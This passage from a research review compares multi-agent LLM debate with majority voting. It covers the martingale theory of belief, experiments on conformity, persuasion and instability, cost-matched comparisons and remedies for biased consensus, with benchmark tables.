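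Guessing would score 50 per cent on the preference labels, and both models scored between 44 and 54 per cent with every method. Voting can only help if the agents already lean towards the right answer, and here they barely did. Three GPT-4 agents did slightly better, scoring 56.1 per cent with a vote and 55.8 per cent after one round of debate. We can't tell from these scores whether voting or debate is better for judging which replies are helpful and harmless.

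Stronger models gave similar results. Qwen2.5-32B scored 75.7 per cent on GSM8K as a single agent, 94.3 with a majority vote and 94.0 after two rounds of debate. On all four tests given to GPT-4, the score after one round of debate was within about a point of the score from voting. Choi and colleagues also tested news summarisation, where a simple majority vote isn't possible because every summary is different. On that task, the overlap between the best agent's summary and a reference summary barely changed from round to round.

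Earlier papers often found that debate beat voting, perhaps partly because of how they marked the answers. A program has to extract the final answer from each agent's text, and it can miss a correct one. Choi and colleagues told agents to put the answer in a fixed format, which gave the GSM8K scores for Qwen in the table. When they instead used the extraction method from Du and colleagues' work, the ranking reversed, with debate scoring 75.3 per cent and voting 67.0. Debating agents may have written their answers in a form that the older program could extract more often.

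### Why counting answers leaves belief unchanged

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why the exchange adds so little. They describe an agent's belief as a list of positive weights, one for each possible answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer is that answer's weight divided by the total. (Formally, the weights define a Dirichlet distribution. The agent draws a set of probabilities from it, then uses those probabilities to draw an answer. Averaging over the first draw gives this ratio.) In each round the agent reads the group's previous answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

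Suppose there are two possible answers and every agent starts with a weight of 3 on the right one and 2 on the wrong one, so each agent is right 60 per cent of the time. On average, three of every five answers are right and two are wrong. Adding these counts to an agent's starting weights gives expected weights of 6 and 4, so its expected belief in the right answer is still 60 per cent.

The general proof has the same steps:

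1. Let *a* be the weight on the right answer and *S* the total weight, so that the belief in the right answer is *p* = *a*/*S*.
2. The agent reads *n* answers. All agents have the same weights, so each answer is right with probability *p*, and the expected number of right answers is *np*.
3. The total weight becomes *S* + *n* whatever the answers are. The expected new belief is therefore (*a* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*).
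4. Since *a* = *pS*, this equals *p*(*S* + *n*)/(*S* + *n*), which is *p*.
5. All agents have read the same answers, so they again have identical weights, and the argument applies to the next round.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. It can still move a long way in a single debate. In the example, one round can have these results.

| Right answers among the five | Chance of this (%) | Each agent's new belief (%) | Chance that a new vote is right (%) |
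|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 30 | 16.3 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 40 | 31.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 34.6 | 60 | 68.3 |
| 4 | 25.9 | 70 | 83.7 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 80 | 94.2 |
| Average | | 60 | 66.7 |

A vote on the first answers is right whenever at least three of the five are right, which happens 68.3 per cent of the time. This is more than eight points above a single agent's 60 per cent. A second vote after the exchange is right only 66.7 per cent of the time, even though the average belief hasn't changed. The exchange has pushed all five agents in the same direction, so their second answers are more likely to be wrong together.

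In a second theorem, Choi and colleagues prove that if the right answer is more likely than any other single answer, the success rate of a vote approaches 100 per cent as the number of independent agents grows, even if each agent is right less than half the time. Their lower bound on the success rate applies only when the number of agents exceeds *K*/Δ², where *K* is the number of possible answers and Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over the runner-up. In the example that means more than 50 agents, so the direct calculation above is more useful for a group of five.

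### How well the theory fits real agents

The martingale proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. Identical agents that all read one another satisfy this condition. A ring of four agents can break it after one round. Suppose each agent starts with a weight of 1 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one, and only the first agent answers correctly. That agent and its two neighbours then have a belief of 40 per cent in the right answer, but the agent opposite, which didn't read the first agent's answer, has a belief of 20 per cent.

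The ring stayed close to the prediction. Choi and colleagues took agents partway through a debate on formal logic, ran the next round five times and averaged the results. With Qwen, accuracy went from 36.3 per cent before the round to an average of 38.6 after it in one case, from 40.0 to 41.0 in another, and from 37.1 to 37.9 in a third. Complete debates fit the prediction less well. When every agent read all the others, the average Qwen agent's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4 per cent in round 1 to 40.5 in round 5.

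The first exchange fits the theorem worst. A lone Qwen agent got 81.4 per cent of the arithmetic problems right, but the debating agents averaged 54.0 per cent in round 1. Elsewhere in the paper the independent answers are round 0, so round 1 is probably the first exchange. If so, accuracy fell by 27 points in that exchange, while the theorem predicts no loss. The agents may have misled one another, or many of them may have reached the 512-token limit before stating an answer.

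The assumption that matters most for the value of debate is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them. Suppose an agent believes the jacket from the earlier example costs €80, and one peer explains that the 25 per cent cut applies to €100. In the model, this explanation adds 1 to the weight on €75, while three other agents answering €80 would add 3 to the weight on €80. The theorem doesn't cover a competent reader, who could check the explanation and accept it however many agents disagreed. Roughly flat scores don't prove that real agents only count answers, since some may accept good arguments while as many others give in to bad ones.

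*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale theorem alongside a rival theory that seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In that theory, a hidden concept underlies each agent's reply, and a correct answer must be present at the start. Training might also teach agents to judge arguments instead of counting answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to prepare reasoning models for debate.

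Choi and colleagues tested how much a bias towards the truth would improve debate. In one version, an agent that gave the right answer kept it from then on, which raised Qwen's average to 82.9 per cent after five rounds. No real system could do this without an answer key, so they also tested two versions that used the majority's answer instead. In the first, agents kept an answer that matched the previous majority, and in the second, they switched to the majority's answer with a probability of 30 per cent. Both averaged 76.3 per cent after two rounds, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the 76.9 per cent from a vote with no debate.

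### Diverse first answers and stated confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, accept the martingale result for ordinary debate and try to avoid it by changing which answers the agents start with and letting agents report their confidence.

The first change is to draw ten answers and choose five that include as many different answers as possible. If only one of the ten is right, a random five would contain it half the time, but this selection will generally include it. This matters because voting cannot pick an answer that no agent has given. The share of questions with at least one right starting answer rose from 79.2 to 91.0 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74.2 to 90.3 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's increase is surprisingly large. Its average number of different answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61, so about three quarters of the added answers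 would have to be right.

The selection makes rare wrong answers more prominent than they would be in a random sample. Zhu and colleagues prove that diverse first answers improve the final result, but the proof assumes that debates with more distinct first answers succeed at least as often as debates with fewer. Their data support the link only weakly. Across 26,624 cases, the correlation between the diversity of first answers and the gain from debate was 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama. The pattern is clearer between subjects than between individual questions. Harder subjects produced more varied first answers, and debate tended to help more on them.

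In the second change, each agent states a confidence from 0 to 10, which the others can use to give some answers more weight. In the example with weights of 3 and 2, suppose a right answer counts for 1.5 on average and a wrong one for 1. The expected belief in the right answer then rises from 60 to 64.7 per cent in one round. This works only if agents are more confident when they are right, and language models tend to be overconfident. Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to reward agents for correct answers and for confidence that matched their correctness.

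The table gives averages of their scores on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA, HellaSwag, MMLU and two science tests, GPQA and ARC-Challenge.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Majority vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate from diverse answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Both changes | 76.0 | 70.8 |

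Both changes together beat the vote by 1.7 points with Qwen and 2.4 with Llama. Zhu and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but on MMLU as a whole, debate from diverse answers scored about two points below the vote with both models.

Training may explain part of the gain from confidence, because four of the six tests also supplied training material. On the other two, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, Llama with trained confidence scored 35.2 and 88.2 per cent, against 29.0 and 83.2 for the vote. Zhu and colleagues also trained agents to pick the best answer without stating their confidence. Starting from diverse answers, these agents averaged 74.0 per cent with Qwen and 70.0 with Llama, which suggests that stated confidence also helped. There is no comparison with a vote among the trained agents, or with a vote that uses as many samples as the debate. With ten initial draws and four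 rounds of revision, the full method generates 30 answers per question, whereas the vote uses five.

### Debating only some questions

Debate corrects some answers and makes others wrong, so a designer might use it only on questions where it helps. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi tested this in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) with Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral 3 8B. They compared a single answer, a vote among three samples, and a debate in which two agents criticised each other before a moderator decided. Each method could generate at most 960 tokens per question.

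On 300 questions from MuSiQue, which require a model to combine facts from several passages, Llama scored 39.7 per cent with one answer, 40.3 with the vote and 43.7 with debate. A selector that picked the right answer whenever any of the three methods produced it would have scored 57.7. For Ministral, the vote was the best single method at 49.0 per cent, and the same selector would have scored 62.7. Some of the selector's advantage over the best single method is due to chance, because three attempts are more likely than one to include a right answer even if the methods are equally good.

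An obvious signal for when to debate is disagreement among the three samples. Llama's results on MuSiQue divide as follows.

| The three samples | Questions | Debate corrects the vote | Debate spoils the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all three samples differ, the vote is right on only 16 per cent of questions, so debate can turn few right answers into wrong ones. But 31 of debate's 47 corrections come from questions on which at least two samples agree. The paper's abstract describes all 31 as unanimous wrong votes, but its results show that only 17 were unanimous. Debating only when all three samples differed raised accuracy over the best single method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant.

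Hu and colleagues then looked for a way to detect the unanimous mistakes. They asked Llama to give one reason its answer might be wrong and to say whether it would change the answer. It changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right. The prompt practically invited a change, so this may reflect following the prompt more than uncertainty about the answers. Either way, the question was useless for deciding when to debate.

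*From Argument Components to Graphs*, a 2026 paper, reports a more encouraging result on a different task, classifying how the parts of an argument relate to one another. Debating every case improved 249 predictions and worsened 236, but it helped to restrict debate to the 14 per cent of cases in which the model was least certain. Below a certain level of confidence, debate improved 54 predictions and worsened 41, while most of the changes to the most confident predictions were for the worse.

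Selective debate also costs less because it takes fewer model calls. *ARMOR-MAD* (2026) gives a formula for the number of calls when agents debate only if their first answers disagree. If *K* agents debate a share *s* of the questions for *T* rounds, they make an average of *K*(1 + *sT*) calls per question. Five agents that debate a quarter of the questions for two rounds make 7.5 calls per question, compared with 15 if they debated every question. But the agents also skip the debate when they have all made the same mistake.

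### Groups that mix different models

Agents from different models may be less likely to share a mistake. Pecher tested such groups in *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), a dissertation at the University of Bath. It starts from the theory that human reasoning evolved for argument, in which people defend their own views lazily but examine other people's critically. Pecher told each agent to point out errors in every other agent's answer, and the agents then revised their own. The main experiment used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and four models, from Ministral 3, with 3 billion parameters, to Mistral Large, with 675 billion.

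The group's performance improved over four rounds and the models' scores moved closer together. When irrelevant text replaced the criticism, the larger models barely changed and the smaller ones got worse. When each model revised alone, scores stayed nearly constant. Groups of four identical small models or four identical large ones didn't improve either, which matches the counting model's prediction.

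In a sample of ten questions, Mistral Large gave fewer right answers in the debate than when revising alone, while the three smaller models gave more. The group may have improved largely because weaker models adopted answers from stronger ones. That would be useful when nobody knows in advance which model is strongest, but it wouldn't show that a group can beat its best member. Pecher also didn't compare debate with a majority vote on the models' first answers, so it's unclear how much of the improvement voting alone would have produced.

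Some questions gave the agents nothing to reason about. The agents talked past one another when asked for the exact words that the Queen speaks to her mirror in Disney's *Snow White*. Although discussion can expose a faulty step in reasoning, it can't supply a quotation that the models don't remember.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) adds evidence that mixed teams are better at overturning a wrong majority. When most first answers were wrong, mixed teams overturned the majority in 63.7 per cent of cases, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of identical agents. Most of these corrections happened in the first exchange.

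### Comparisons at equal cost

Comparing a vote among five answers with a debate that generates fifteen favours debate, because the vote could use the other ten calls for more samples. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* equalises the number of answers across 23 small models, comparing a debate between three agents over three rounds with a vote among nine independent samples from the same model. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonSenseQA. More answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, so the discussion was correcting errors. Against the nine-sample vote, however, debate had no advantage on GSM8K or MMLU, and it lost by 2.3 points on CommonSenseQA.

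Debate costs more than voting even when both use the same number of calls, because its agents also read one another's answers. Hu and colleagues' limit did not account for this reading either, since it covered only the text that the models wrote. On MuSiQue, Llama wrote a median of 518 tokens in debates and 26 in votes, and the estimated cost per question was about 2.4 times as high for debate. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) offers a theory of how to divide a token budget between reasoning and reading shared text.

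*Remember and Reweight* (2026) tests a more elaborate debate, in which agents draw on a memory of earlier experience and give more weight to confident answers. With three agents and three rounds, this method had a higher average accuracy than a nine-sample vote on all three models tested. But the memory gives the agents information that independent samples lack, so the gain may not come from the discussion itself.

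Reasoning models could behave differently, since they already check much of their work before answering. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested one small model, Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, in groups of ten agents. The agents changed their answers in 2.2 to 6.1 per cent of cases, compared with 42 to 90 per cent for similarly sized models without reasoning. On one test, debate raised accuracy by four points, but agents that reviewed their own answers alone did slightly better. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, debate used 22,346 tokens per question, while a single agent used 1,811.

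A search in October 2026 found no comparison of debate and voting with equal compute on that year's frontier reasoning models. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) does run debates with recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, and varies which agent replies to which and in what tone. A direct test would give the same frontier model the same number of tokens for debate as for voting over independent samples, counting both the tokens it reads and those it writes. It would also need questions hard enough that the first answers are often wrong, because neither method can correct much when the model already gets nearly every question right.

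## Why agents in a debate come to agree

Most debates end with nearly all the agents giving the same answer. One agent may have convinced the others with a good argument, or agents in the minority may have followed the majority. Some agents might have changed their answers on a second attempt even without a debate.

### Three causes of a flip

A flip is a change in an agent's answer from one round to the next. Conformity is flipping because other agents hold a different answer, whatever their reasons, while persuasion is flipping because of the reasons they give. Instability is the tendency to flip without seeing any other agent's answer.

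Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these causes by having agents revise the same first answer under different conditions. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and disagreed on 1,048. Eight of those lacked later data, leaving 1,040 questions and 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again in three separate conversations: one with no information about the other agents, one that showed their answers, and one that showed their answers and reasoning.

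Suppose an agent's first answer to the jacket problem is €80. If it changes this answer when it reconsiders alone, the flip counts as instability. If it keeps €80 alone but switches to €75 when it sees that a peer chose €75, the flip counts as conformity. If it switches only after reading the peer's reasoning, the flip counts as persuasion. The 5,200 pairs divide as follows.

| Pattern | Pairs | Share (%) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
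|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instability | 1,923 | 37.0 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Conformity | 960 | 18.5 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Persuasion | 487 | 9.4 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8 | – | – | – |
| No change | 1,687 | 32.4 | – | – | – |

Hao and colleagues report a conformity rate of 29.3 per cent, counting only the 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer when alone. Without that control, conformity would have looked much more common. Agents changed their answers 2,436 times after seeing only their peers' answers, but in 1,342 of those cases the same agent also changed its answer when alone, though not always to the same one.

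Persuasion did no better than conformity, producing 146 corrections and 166 new errors. However, these agents had already kept their own answers after seeing the others' answers without arguments, so they aren't typical of all agents that read an argument.

The categories describe patterns of answers, but the causes of those patterns are less certain. Each agent reconsidered alone only once, so an unstable agent might keep its answer that time, then switch by chance to a peer's answer in the next conversation and be counted as conforming. The wording of the request also affects how often answers change. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 per cent of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7 per cent when told to reconsider.

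Models also differ widely in how often they change their answers when they reconsider. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer 11.9 per cent of the time when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus did so 74.1 per cent of the time. When Qwen3-Plus could see its peers' answers, the rate fell to 47.8 per cent. Hao and colleagues suggest that seeing those answers may have steadied a model that is very unstable when it reconsiders.

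### Whether following others does harm

An earlier abstract of *Not All Flips Are Conformity* called conformity mostly harmful and reported that 57 to 77 per cent of cases went from right to wrong. The revised paper withdraws that conclusion. Corrections were at least as common as new errors in all eight combinations of model and test, although the difference was statistically clear only in the main experiment.

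An agent can copy the right answer only if a peer has given it. Among the 1,811 pairs in which the agent was wrong and kept its answer when alone, 891 had no peer with the right answer, and only 205 had a majority of peers who were right. Hao and colleagues therefore compared wrong agents that had a peer with the right answer to agents that were right at first and could be led astray, adjusting for how many peers shared the agent's first answer. When agents saw only their peers' answers, 33.1 per cent of the first group switched to the right answer and 24.4 per cent of the second switched to a wrong one. Adding the peers' reasoning raised these rates to 40.4 and 32.1 per cent, so it made agents more likely to change their answers but hardly any better at choosing when to do so.

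The number of peers with the right answer had a strong effect. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues took 250 cases in which an agent was wrong and wrote the four peers' answers themselves, with no reasoning attached. The agent ended up right in 5.6 per cent of cases when no peer was right, 14.0 per cent when one was, 61.2 per cent when two were and 89.2 per cent when three were. A single right answer had little effect against three agents that shared a wrong one. But when there were two right answers and two copies of the same wrong one, agents chose the right one more often than not, so they weren't only counting answers.

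The exchange improved individual answers more than reconsidering alone did, but it didn't improve the group's decisions overall. On the disputed questions, the agents' average accuracy was 36.9 per cent at first, 42.2 per cent after reconsidering alone and 45.9 per cent after reading their peers' reasoning. A majority vote over all 4,900 questions scored 76.22 per cent with the first answers and 77.35 per cent after either reconsidering alone or the full exchange. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected 107 group decisions and made another 107 wrong. It also used 57 per cent more tokens.

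### Good answers and convincing text

Hao and colleagues tested what makes a wrong answer convincing by showing an agent one peer's wrong answer and varying the text that came with it. The peer gave only the answer, asserted that it was correct, added generic text that did not help solve the problem, or gave plausible but faulty reasoning about the question. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

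| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) | Qwen3-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Answer and assertion | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Answer and generic text | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Answer and faulty reasoning | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

Generic text made GPT-4o more likely to accept the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely, while faulty reasoning about the question was the most effective at misleading all three models. The rates of accepting wrong answers are much higher than they would be in an ordinary debate, because the 500 cases came from questions on which GPT-4o had already shown signs of being misled. That selection also makes the comparison between models unfair to GPT-4o. The faulty reasoning was longer than the other messages, so length may explain some of its effect.

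### Ten agents with and without peers

*The Cost of Consensus* uses a similar control with smaller models and a longer debate. Ten copies of a model answer a question, exchange answers twice and then vote. The paper describes this as three rounds because it counts the first answers as a round. In each exchange, an agent reads the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of all nine others.

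In one control, isolated self-correction, the ten agents revise their answers the same number of times without seeing one another's work. In the other, they read solutions to unrelated problems, which make the prompt longer but contain nothing about the question. Both controls also end with a vote among ten agents. If debate works because agents learn from each other's reasoning, it should outperform both controls.

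The tests were GSM-Hard and MMLU-Hard, the paper's name for a selection from five difficult MMLU subjects, including college physics and formal logic. Each score is the percentage of questions the team, or the single agent, answered correctly.

| Test and model | Single agent | Debate | Unrelated solutions | Self-correction | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
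| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

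Debate scored below self-correction in every row of the table and, according to the paper, used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In the worst case, Ministral on GSM-Hard, debate scored 20.7 per cent, compared with 24.7 for the single agent and 48.3 for self-correction.

Self-correction does surprisingly well here, given that Huang and colleagues found it harmful. But its score comes from a vote among ten agents, and the first prompt limited each agent to four lines of working, so a second attempt also gave each agent more room to reason. A single Qwen agent with a larger token limit and instructions to work carefully matched the self-correcting team's score of 66.7 per cent on MMLU-Hard in one attempt, using only 619 tokens.

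The paper explains debate's poor results with three measures: how often agents adopted the majority's previous answer, how often right answers became wrong, and how often the team's vote was wrong even though at least one agent had the right answer. The table also reports how often wrong answers became right.

| Test and model | Adopted majority answer (%) | Right answers lost (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answer outvoted (points) |
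|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 73.4 | 6.9 | 18.8 | 5.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 26.5 | 70.0 | 10.7 | 32.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 58.4 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 85.5 | 12.9 | 18.9 | 13.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 80.5 | 14.8 | 17.7 | 19.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 70.2 | 21.4 | 15.8 | 24.3 |

The 85.5 per cent figure probably overstates how many agents gave up their own answers. The paper's main text describes agents abandoning their reasoning to adopt the majority's answer, but two appendices define the measure as the share of all agents whose answer matches the majority's. Agreement among the Qwen agents on MMLU-Hard was already 87.2 per cent before any exchange, so most of the agents that matched the majority may not have changed their answers. Agents that read only unrelated solutions were still counted as adopting the majority's answer 25.4 per cent of the time,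 about the rate expected by chance with four options.

Ministral lost 70 per cent of its right answers on GSM-Hard, but conformity wasn't the main cause here either, since agreement within the team was lower after debate (42.3 per cent) than after self-correction (55.2 per cent). The paper attributes the loss to the extra text, which seems to have disrupted the model's reasoning. Unrelated solutions also lowered its score. In 96 of 100 cases that self-correction solved and debate did not, at least one agent had the right answer before the exchange, and in 56 a majority did. Qwen's losses on the same test come mostly from instability, since its agents lost 6.9 per cent of their right answers in debate and 6.2 per cent when they revised alone.

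The measure of outvoted answers can mislead because it counts a team as having the right answer even if only one of ten agents guessed it. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was larger after self-correction than after debate for all three models. The share of questions on which at least one agent still had the right answer is more informative. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, that share was 74.3 per cent after debate and 87.7 per cent after self-correction, so debate had removed right answers that a better method of choosing could have used.

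Some of the differences are fragile. Every row in the tables rests on 100 questions, each run three times, except Qwen's row for GSM-Hard, which covers 1,017 problems. Neither of Llama's deficits against self-correction was statistically significant. When the experimenters made Qwen's sampling more random, its six-point deficit on MMLU-Hard became a lead of 1.7 points, which could be chance. A limit of 350 tokens exaggerated Ministral's deficit on MMLU-Hard by leaving 82.2 per cent of its final debate answers unreadable. Raising the limit to 1,024 cut the deficit from 26.3 points to 3.3. On GSM-Hard, at most 0.9 per cent of answers were unreadable, so truncation can't explain the collapse there.

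The main experiments cover only small models, one revision prompt and agents without assigned roles. A trial with Qwen2.5-32B on GSM-Hard gave a similar result, with debate scoring 58.6 per cent and self-correction 63.0 per cent. Agreement reached 96.5 per cent, and no team changed its answer in the second exchange. Agents using the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B seldom changed their answers, and their final agreement was at least 98 per cent, compared with 42 to 90 per cent in the teams of small models without reasoning.

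### When weaker agents join stronger ones

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested what happens when agents of unequal ability debate. They formed groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest model on all three tests and Mistral the weakest. The table shows the percentage of correct votes before and after debate for six of the ten groups, averaged over five runs of 100 questions.

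| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

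All ten groups did worse on CommonSenseQA after debate, although some of the drops were under a point. Replacing one Llama agent with Mistral roughly doubled the loss from debate on all three tests. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6 per cent on MMLU. Voting with two weaker Mistral agents reduced this to 65.8 per cent, and debate lowered it by another seven points.

Debate didn't always favour the weaker agents. A group of one GPT agent and two Llama agents gained 3.0 points on MMLU and 4.4 on GSM8K. Six of the ten groups improved on GSM8K, where a reader can check each step of a solution. Bad arguments are harder to expose on CommonSenseQA because its wrong options are plausible.

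Wynn and colleagues found more flips from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent had given it. This fits conformity, but the agents may also have been less sure of those answers, since an agent tends to be alone with the right answer on hard questions. No agents in the experiment revised their answers alone, so we can't tell how many of the flips would have happened without a debate. Hao and colleagues provide better evidence that the number of peers supporting an answer matters, because they constructed the peers' answers and changed nothing else.

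### What predicts a good correction

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses logic puzzles to examine more closely how agents correct mistakes. Each character in a puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. In one four-person puzzle, Rachel claims that she and Violet have the same role, Violet claims that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia claims that exactly one of those two is telling the truth. In the solution, Rachel and Violet are both knights, which makes Olivia's claim false. Olivia is a knave, and the fourth character, Peter, is the spy.

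Such puzzles have a single solution, and a program can check every part of it. Each agent first assigns a role to every character. The agents then discuss one character at a time, and each agent keeps or changes the role it assigned before they move to the next character. A majority vote settles each character's role, and another model breaks ties. Wu and colleagues could therefore see at which step an agent changed its answer and whether the change was correct.

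The experiments started with a team of three different models, with strong, medium and weak reasoning ability, and varied one feature at a time, including team size, the mix of models, the order of discussion, the number of passes and whether agents could see each other's confidence. The models' reasoning ability and the team's diversity mattered most. Changing the order or showing confidence brought only limited gains.

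Agents in the minority were less likely to correct a mistake independently, and successful teams were those that overturned a wrong majority. Improvement was most closely associated with changes that followed valid arguments. This is a correlation, and models that recognise a valid argument are probably also better at solving the puzzle alone. But it fits the finding that reasoning ability matters more than the debate's format.

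### How a small bias becomes a consensus

A group can also settle on a choice that each agent favoured only slightly at first. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, ICML 2026) models this process with equations that physicists use for magnets. In a magnet, each atom tends to align with its neighbours, while heat disturbs the alignment. In a debate, conformity corresponds to the alignment, and randomness in the agents' answers corresponds to heat.

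Suppose there are two options, counted as +1 and −1, and let *m* be the average of the agents' choices. For a large group of identical agents that all read one another, the simplest form of the model is:

next *m* = tanh[(*J* × *m* + *h*)/*T*]

Here *J* is the strength of conformity, *h* is the agents' own lean towards one option, and *T* is the amount of randomness. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. If conformity outweighs randomness (*J* > *T*), even a tiny lean can grow until nearly all the agents choose the same option.

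The table shows this for *J* = 1 and *h* = 0.05, starting with 55 per cent of agents on the favoured option.

| Randomness | First answers (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | Round 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 0.5 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 79.7 | 92.9 | 97.4 |
| *T* = 2 | 55.0 | 53.7 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 52.7 |

The change between these outcomes is abrupt in a very large group and gradual in a group of three to ten. The equation does not depend on whether the favoured option is right, so a lean towards the right answer grows in the same way as a lean towards a wrong one. In the counting model of Choi and colleagues, by contrast, the expected belief stays constant because agents respond in proportion to the answers they read. Okawa's agents can respond more than proportionally, like the GPT-4o agents whose accuracy rose from 14.0 to 61.2 per cent when a second peer had the right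 answer.

Okawa first observed the effect in two realistic tasks. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano recommended share portfolios over seven rounds, and groups of six agents judged whether a reply by GPT-3.5 or one by GPT-4 was better. A model's randomness setting is also called temperature. At low temperatures, the investment agents converged on American shares within one or two exchanges, and the GPT-3.5 judges converged on replies from their own model. Investment returns and agreement with human judges also fell. At higher temperatures, the initial biases had less influence.

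Raising the temperature may reduce agreement less on questions with a right answer. Hao and colleagues found conformity rates between 26 and 29 per cent at all three temperatures they tried on GPQA-Diamond, while instability increased. In *The Cost of Consensus*, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 made Qwen's first answers more varied, but final agreement on MMLU-Hard fell only from 90.1 to 87.2 per cent.

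### Remedies for conformity

Telling agents to aim for the truth is the easiest remedy, but it has worked poorly. Wynn and colleagues told their agents that only correct answers would be rewarded. The agents still abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

Hao and colleagues tried a prompt that encouraged independence. They first used the answer key to select agents that were right, had kept their answers when alone and were at high risk of conforming. Among these agents, the prompt reduced harmful conformity by 13.6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 14.6. A real system has no answer key, so they then gave the prompt to the fifth of agents most likely to copy a peer, whether or not their own answers were right. The prompt reduced harmful flips among those agents by 1.4 points, but it also reduced corrections by 2.1, and accuracy showed no detectable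 improvement.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tried hiding who had written each answer. When two agents disagree, they measure how often one of them switches to its peer's answer and how often it keeps its own. They adapt their counting model so that the weight an agent adds for an answer can depend on whose answer it is. The gap between the two rates is:

(weight already on the peer's answer − weight already on its own + extra weight for a peer − extra weight for itself) ÷ total weight

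Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 on each answer, then adds 4 for the peer's and 1 for its own. The total is 11, so it switches with a probability of 7/11 and keeps its answer with a probability of 4/11. If it can't tell which answer is its own, it has to add the same weight to both, and the gap between the two probabilities disappears. For Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, removing the agents' names reduced the gap from 0.608 to 0.024. With the names shown, most of the models favoured the peer's answer, although Mistral-7B favoured its own on GSM8K.

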